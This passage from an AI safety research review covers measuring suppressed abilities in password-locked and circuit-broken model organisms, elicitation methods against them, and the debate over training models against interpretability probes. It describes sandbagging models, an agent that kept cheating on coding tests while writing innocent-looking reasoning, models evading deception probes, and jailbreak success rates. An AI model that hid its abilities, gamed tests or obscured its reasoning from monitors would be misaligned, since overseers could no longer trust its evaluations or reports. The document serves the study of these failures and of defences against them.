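| Method | Base, ordinary lock | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, ordinary lock | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 57.0 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.1 |
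| Fine-tuning with adapters | 39.2 | 55.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 58.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Adjusted attention heads | 52.3 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

Circuit breakers made the instruct model's abilities harder to elicit. The best method reached 39.2%, while three methods exceeded 50% on the ordinary lock. But a prefilled opening worked as well on the circuit-broken base model as on the ordinary lock, so circuit breakers don't reliably protect against even a simple prompt trick.

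Fine-tuning worked better on the circuit-broken models than on the ordinary locks, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found. Too few demonstrations may explain the poor results on the ordinary locks, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of them for multiple-choice questions. But that wouldn't explain why the same amount of training worked better once the researchers added rerouting.

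### Why the results differ

The studies used different organisms and different scores:

| Study | Circuit-broken organism | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Their own, from Qwen2.5-1.5B | Recovery | −11% with grafting, at most 19% with other methods |
| Le and colleagues | Released by Hofstätter and colleagues | Recovery | 89% by answer letter, 35% in coherent text |
| Tan and colleagues | Their own, from three larger models | Recovery | Close to zero with a single-layer graft |
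| Niyigaba and colleagues | Released by Hofstätter and colleagues | Accuracy | Up to 60.8% (base) and 39.2% (instruct) |

The same gain in accuracy can be a different recovery, depending on the model's accuracy with the password. If a model's locked accuracy is 15%, raising it to 39% is a recovery of 40% when its accuracy with the password is 75%, and 60% when that accuracy is 55%. Niyigaba and colleagues don't report accuracy with the password alongside these results, so readers can't convert their figures into recovery.

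The difficulty of recovering a suppressed ability also varies between circuit-broken organisms. The same grafting method had a recovery of −11% on one and 89% on another, judged by the answer letter. The strength of the rerouting, the layers it covers and the original model could all contribute to this difference.

Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. A forced-choice score compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, so it can be high even if the model can't write a sensible sentence. When Le and colleagues let the released organism write freely after grafting, its text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required coherence. On ordinary locks, the text stayed coherent. They warn that forced-choice scores overstate elicitation from circuit-broken models. The accuracies that Niyigaba and colleagues report may also be too high, because they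 don't measure coherence.

The score an auditor should use depends on what the test is for. Grafting sets the same value for every question, so it can't supply the correct letter. A high forced-choice score is therefore good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but poor evidence that someone could get usable instructions out of it. Testing for usable instructions requires written answers, but the 2026 results on circuit-broken organisms come from multiple-choice questions. The finding that only fine-tuning brought out the ability to write code still comes from a single paper, *The Elicitation Game*.

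### What organisms built to hide abilities can show

These experiments show that rerouting can make a suppressed ability much harder to measure. The result may not extend to ordinary circuit breakers, because the researchers deliberately trained a lock first and then used rerouting to protect it.

Training methods other than rerouting can also make elicitation fail. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold code security flaws that a weaker reviewer would miss. They used TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. An ordinary password-locked model reported 0.7% of the difficult flaws at first and 61.4% after two steps of training on a weaker model's answers. The TAR-trained model reported none at first and 7.8% after the same training.

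Finke and colleagues argue that a useful model organism must withhold only what its overseer couldn't find, keep withholding it under elicitation, and retain the ability it hides. Without the last property, a failed attempt at elicitation is uninformative, because the ability may be gone. In its private reasoning, their organism still identified the flaws about as often as the original model did.

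Their results also show that elicitation can damage the ability it is meant to reveal. After 64 steps of training on unrelated chat, the original model, which had no password lock, found 32.0% of the difficult flaws, down from 71.2%. The password-locked model found 31.4% after the same training. An auditor who compared this with 71.2% would think the lock was still suppressing more than half of the model's ability, when the model was doing about as well as the original did after that training.

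### Keeping the model from before the training

A developer who adds circuit breakers can test the model from before that training, an option that an auditor of a sandbagging model usually lacks. Le and colleagues restored the ordinary lock by removing one adapter. Zou and colleagues also trained their circuit breakers as adapters, so a developer who keeps the earlier weights can measure the earlier model's dangerous abilities without defeating the defense.

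The earlier model's score is also the more cautious estimate for an open-weight release, because attackers may get around the circuit breakers in a way the evaluators missed. But it doesn't measure how much help a user could get from the finished model, so the developer has to test both models.

An earlier checkpoint can't reveal abilities that the model gained in later training, so a developer who continues training after adding the circuit breakers needs a new comparison. The earlier checkpoint may also have been sandbagging already. Removing the rerouting adapter left the password lock in place, so an auditor with only that checkpoint would still have had to get past the lock. Outside auditors depend on the developer to share the earlier weights. Auditors without those weights face roughly the same task as the second team in the game run by Taylor and colleagues. That team couldn't reliably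 tell a model that was hiding an ability from one that wasn't.

### A test on an ordinary safety-trained model

Researchers could find out whether ordinary circuit breakers interfere with ability tests by starting with a model that does well on a sensitive subject and has no lock. They would give one copy circuit breakers trained on harmful text about that subject and another copy ordinary refusal training on the same material. A third, similar model trained without the relevant knowledge would show how much of any improvement came from teaching instead of elicitation.

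The evaluators would then try the same elicitation methods on every model, including the original. These would be better prompts, prefilled openings, edits to activations, and fine-tuning on one to several hundred demonstrations. Testing the original would show how much the methods themselves damage performance. The evaluators would need to score written answers for correctness and coherence, as well as multiple-choice questions, and report how many demonstrations each method needed.

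If the circuit-breaker copy recovered the ability as easily as the refusal-trained copy, evaluators could test it with their usual methods. If it needed far more demonstrations, or never reached the original's score even after allowing for damage, a low score on a model with circuit breakers would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

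## Should developers train on a model's internals at all?

A developer who worries that training on activations would damage audits could avoid it altogether. Some writers on AI safety recommend this, while others think it is too early for such a rule. Both groups argue mostly about probes and the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, so their arguments apply only indirectly to circuit breakers and LAT.

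### The case for a ban

The best-known version of the rule comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the internal method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method. People use these techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on the results teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors aligned thoughts and partly favors unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

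Mowshowitz's evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which is about written reasoning. OpenAI penalized a coding agent when its chain of thought showed that it intended to cheat. At first the agent became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking reasoning.

Mowshowitz applies the rule broadly. If developers fix only the flaws in a training environment that a monitor exposes, they may push the model toward cheating that the monitor can't detect. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. He also expects a monitor that is updated during training to fail in essentially the same way as a frozen one. The later probe experiments count against this prediction, at least for small models, since updated probes made answers much less harmful while frozen ones mostly failed.

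His argument assumes that, under enough pressure, evading the detector will be easier for a model than behaving well. This is plausible when cheating earns the highest reward, but less so when the model can earn as much reward without cheating.

A related objection is that interpretability should serve as a test set, which researchers keep out of training so that they can check the result fairly. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls this the strongest concern. One commenter on his post argues that when developers train on behavior, auditors can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. But if developers train on activations and the bad behavior seems to disappear, it may only be hidden, and auditors have no deeper level to check.

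The argument against training on internals depends on assuming that no independent detector survives the training. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, so if training breaks linear probes, nonlinear ones might still work. So might activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also doubts that developers have much of a test set to protect yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

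### The case for finding out

Nanda argues that researchers should find out what these methods do, but he doesn't claim that developers should use them on their most advanced models. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow measures of behavior but forbid measures of internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

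His case depends on the premise that the research is unlikely to cause harm before people understand the risks. He thinks companies would adopt the methods only for a large gain, because they would have to change complex training software. The commenter disagrees and expects companies to use any method that seems to work until someone proves that it causes obfuscation, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

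Nanda worries more about regularly retrained probes than about frozen ones. A model that evades a frozen probe may still be readable with a new one, whereas repeated retraining pushes it toward representations that no probe can read. He also expected retraining to make the method more effective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* later supported that expectation but didn't find the damage he feared, since newly fitted probes worked about as well as before. Those runs were short and used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the damage could still appear under heavier training.

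### Can training use a detector without wearing it out?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to inform AI safety, accepts Mowshowitz's argument as it applies to language models. He writes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability becomes so good that no bad thoughts can go undetected, which he considers unlikely.

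Byrnes defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and produce a reward. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants without directly training the beliefs that triggered it. His argument depends on this separation, which language models lack. He acknowledged in a later note that even with the separation, a system that happened to find an undetected way to deceive would learn to repeat it.

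*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) argues that reinforcement learning already offers some protection. It relies on a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. In the usual methods, the update to the weights is proportional to

A(y) · ∇ log P(y)

where y is an answer the model wrote, P(y) is its probability, and A(y) is how far its reward was above average. A probe's score can change A(y), but the gradient never passes through the probe, so it contains no direct instruction to write the same text with different activations.

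In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, the reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the model writes one response of each kind, the average reward is 2/3. Subtracting that average gives an advantage A of 4/3 for the undetected lie, 1/3 for the truth and −5/3 for the detected lie. Training therefore still pushes the model toward undetected lies, four times as strongly as toward the truth. Taufeeque and colleagues found that stronger penalties for triggering the detector and for departing from the original model made honest behavior more likely.

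The protection is incomplete. The July post reports that when Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for producing harmful text that evaded a probe, about 30% of the evasion remained even when the original and trained models read identical text. The post suggests that the model had to change more because no honest answer earned a high reward. Its argument therefore depends on the model being able to find an honest strategy, and on other measures that training leaves intact.

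*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a third approach. Goodfire wants to see what each training example would teach a model and choose which parts to keep. For example, if a text contains math written in pirate speech, the developer might want the model to learn only the math. McGrath says that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model ends up representing what the data teaches in another way. He calls the alternative "not fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention should leave gradient descent an easy route to the desired result.

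This assumes that the tools correctly identify the relevant parts of the update. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a discussion Satya Benson started, one critic objects that choosing parts of the gradient helps only if developers can interpret all of them correctly. Otherwise, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. Replying to critics elsewhere, McGrath said he would endorse such techniques in a risky setting, such as a frontier training run, only with a strong solution for keeping an independent test.

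### Do these arguments cover circuit breakers and LAT?

None of these writers takes a position on circuit breakers or LAT, so the last two columns of the table are inferences, drawn by comparing the wording of each argument with the published loss functions.

| Argument | Training it discusses | Does it cover rerouting? | Does it cover LAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's rule | Training on the model's method or on interpretability results | Yes, if read literally | Unclear, since the loss is on the output |
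| Held-out test | Training against a detector that reads internals | Only if it damages the detectors auditors use | Same condition |
| Nanda's case for research | Probe losses, probe rewards and altered activations | Yes, as a loss on internals | Yes, as altered activations |
| Byrnes's warning | Any system that reads activations and feeds the loss or reward | Yes | No, since nothing scores the activations |
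| Goodfire's plan | Probe rewards and control over what the data teaches | No | No |
| The July 2026 post | Mainly probe scores as rewards | No | No |

The defense based on reinforcement learning doesn't apply to rerouting, because rerouting's gradient passes directly through the activations it scores. Most of these writers also assume that the main task might reward the model for keeping the harmful behavior, but rerouting doesn't reward this. A ban broad enough to include rerouting would therefore need evidence from circuit-breaker models, and the writers mostly discuss other kinds of training.

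### How much is there to gain?

The risk may not be worth taking if training on outputs works just as well. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO, which trains only on outputs, with three ways of steering activations while a model runs. Contrastive activation addition adds a fixed vector, probe steering uses a probe's direction, and flow steering learns a more flexible change. All four methods used the same number of examples from the same safety data.

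The table shows average percentages across three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each cell gives the result before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. AIM is a handwritten role-play jailbreak, and refusal suppression is an instruction not to use the usual language of refusal.

| Method | AIM success | Refusal-suppression success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
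| None | 41.1, then 73.5 | 28.8, then 39.4 | 20.5, then 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7, then 43.6 | 1.7, then 14.9 | 27.7, then 17.5 |
| Contrastive addition | 40.7, then 73.9 | 29.1, then 39.8 | 21.7, then 16.4 |
| Probe steering | 40.9, then 73.5 | 28.9, then 39.1 | 20.3, then 16.4 |
| Flow steering | 30.8, then 60.2 | 19.8, then 35.8 | 28.1, then 30.8 |

DPO gave by far the best protection, even after fine-tuning had undone much of it. Flow steering matched or beat DPO in some tests with small sets of high-quality contrasting examples, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.9% to 61.6%.

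These results don't show that DPO beats circuit breakers or LAT. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, whereas circuit breakers and LAT retrain them. Both also did much better than ordinary refusal training against standard attacks. Guan and colleagues tested only two fixed jailbreaks. A fair test would use the same data to train one model with each of DPO, circuit breakers and LAT, then attack each model with methods designed to defeat its defense.

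The same work provides good evidence for reading activations without training on them. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for the best text monitor, and needed much less additional compute. Using a probe to block harmful answers from a DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B that had lost much of its safety in fine-tuning cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2% and slightly increased over-refusal.

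A developer with a good probe can get much of the benefit by using it as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims by about 31% by using probes and inserted corrections with the untrained model, and by 58% with the full system, which also used training and a search over 32 possible corrections. These are Goodfire's own results. They suggest that training can add something, but developers who report only the gain over an unmonitored model will overstate the benefit of training, because the relevant comparison is with a monitored one.

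### Proposed safeguards

A held-out detector is one that never influences training. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the training detector. Suppose a model could give 1,000 kinds of harmful answer, of which the training detector misses 200 and the held-out detector misses 100. If training removes everything the training detector catches, those 200 remain. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, the held-out detector still catches 180 of them, or 90%. If all 100 of its misses are among the 200, it catches only 100 of them, or half. The July post recommends validation probes that use other data and other layers, but says that researchers still need to measure how closely different monitors' mistakes match.

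Refitting a probe after training can account for changes in the model's representations, but the auditor needs examples of the misbehavior the probe is meant to detect. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model in a coding environment where it could see the test and write the expected answer directly into its code. According to the July post, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, including for probes fitted after training. A new probe fitted to examples of that cheat scored 1.00. The representations drifted even without a probe penalty, so auditors should refit their probes after ordinary reinforcement learning too.

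Keeping the earlier checkpoint gives auditors a version whose internals nobody has trained against. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes evaluating that version, making it as widely available as the new one, and doing no capability training after the training on internals. The post argues that one round of training against a detector removes the bad behaviors it catches, but further capability training creates new ones, and each new round against the detector selects for those it misses. It also suggests running both versions side by side, so that signs of bad intent in the earlier one warn of the same problem in the new one. Its author doubts that a company would shut down both if such signs appeared.

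Publishing the earlier checkpoint would defeat the purpose of a defense against misuse, because attackers could use the unprotected model. Developers of circuit breakers could instead share it only with auditors. The rule against later capability training would be more useful to them, since that training could teach the model to work with its rerouted activations.

Developers could extend the idea of a held-out detector by training with one family of interpretability tools and reserving another for audits. Goodfire proposes training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with activation oracles or automated investigators, when a slower and more thorough check is practical. McGrath describes this as hypothetical and acknowledges that interpretability tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit their independence.

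*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can still make a model's written reasoning look safe while hiding bad behavior. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. If activations behave similarly, keeping a tool out of the loss won't guarantee that it still works, and developers will have to check.

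### What developers say they do

In 2025, OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure directly on the chains of thought, or written reasoning, of frontier reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests for tracking how readable its models' reasoning remains, and reports that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Mowshowitz quotes a remark that Anthropic has the same policy, while a commenter on Nanda's post claims that Anthropic originally did optimize against the chain of thought, but both claims are secondhand.

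Developers have said less about activations. Goodfire trains with probes run on a frozen copy of the model. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that he would be very surprised to see frontier developers train on internals in the near future. When a commenter asked why a probe's score couldn't be part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be easier than the other methods. According to a later reply, the software work would take a few days at most. Nanda also noted that reward models, which developers have long used, are much like a probe on the last layer.

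A policy on written reasoning doesn't automatically apply to activations. The July post argues that penalizing a chain of thought damages something people can read directly, whereas activations were never readable without tools. That difference matters less now that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI run activation classifiers as safeguards, because training that made activations harder to read could weaken those classifiers.
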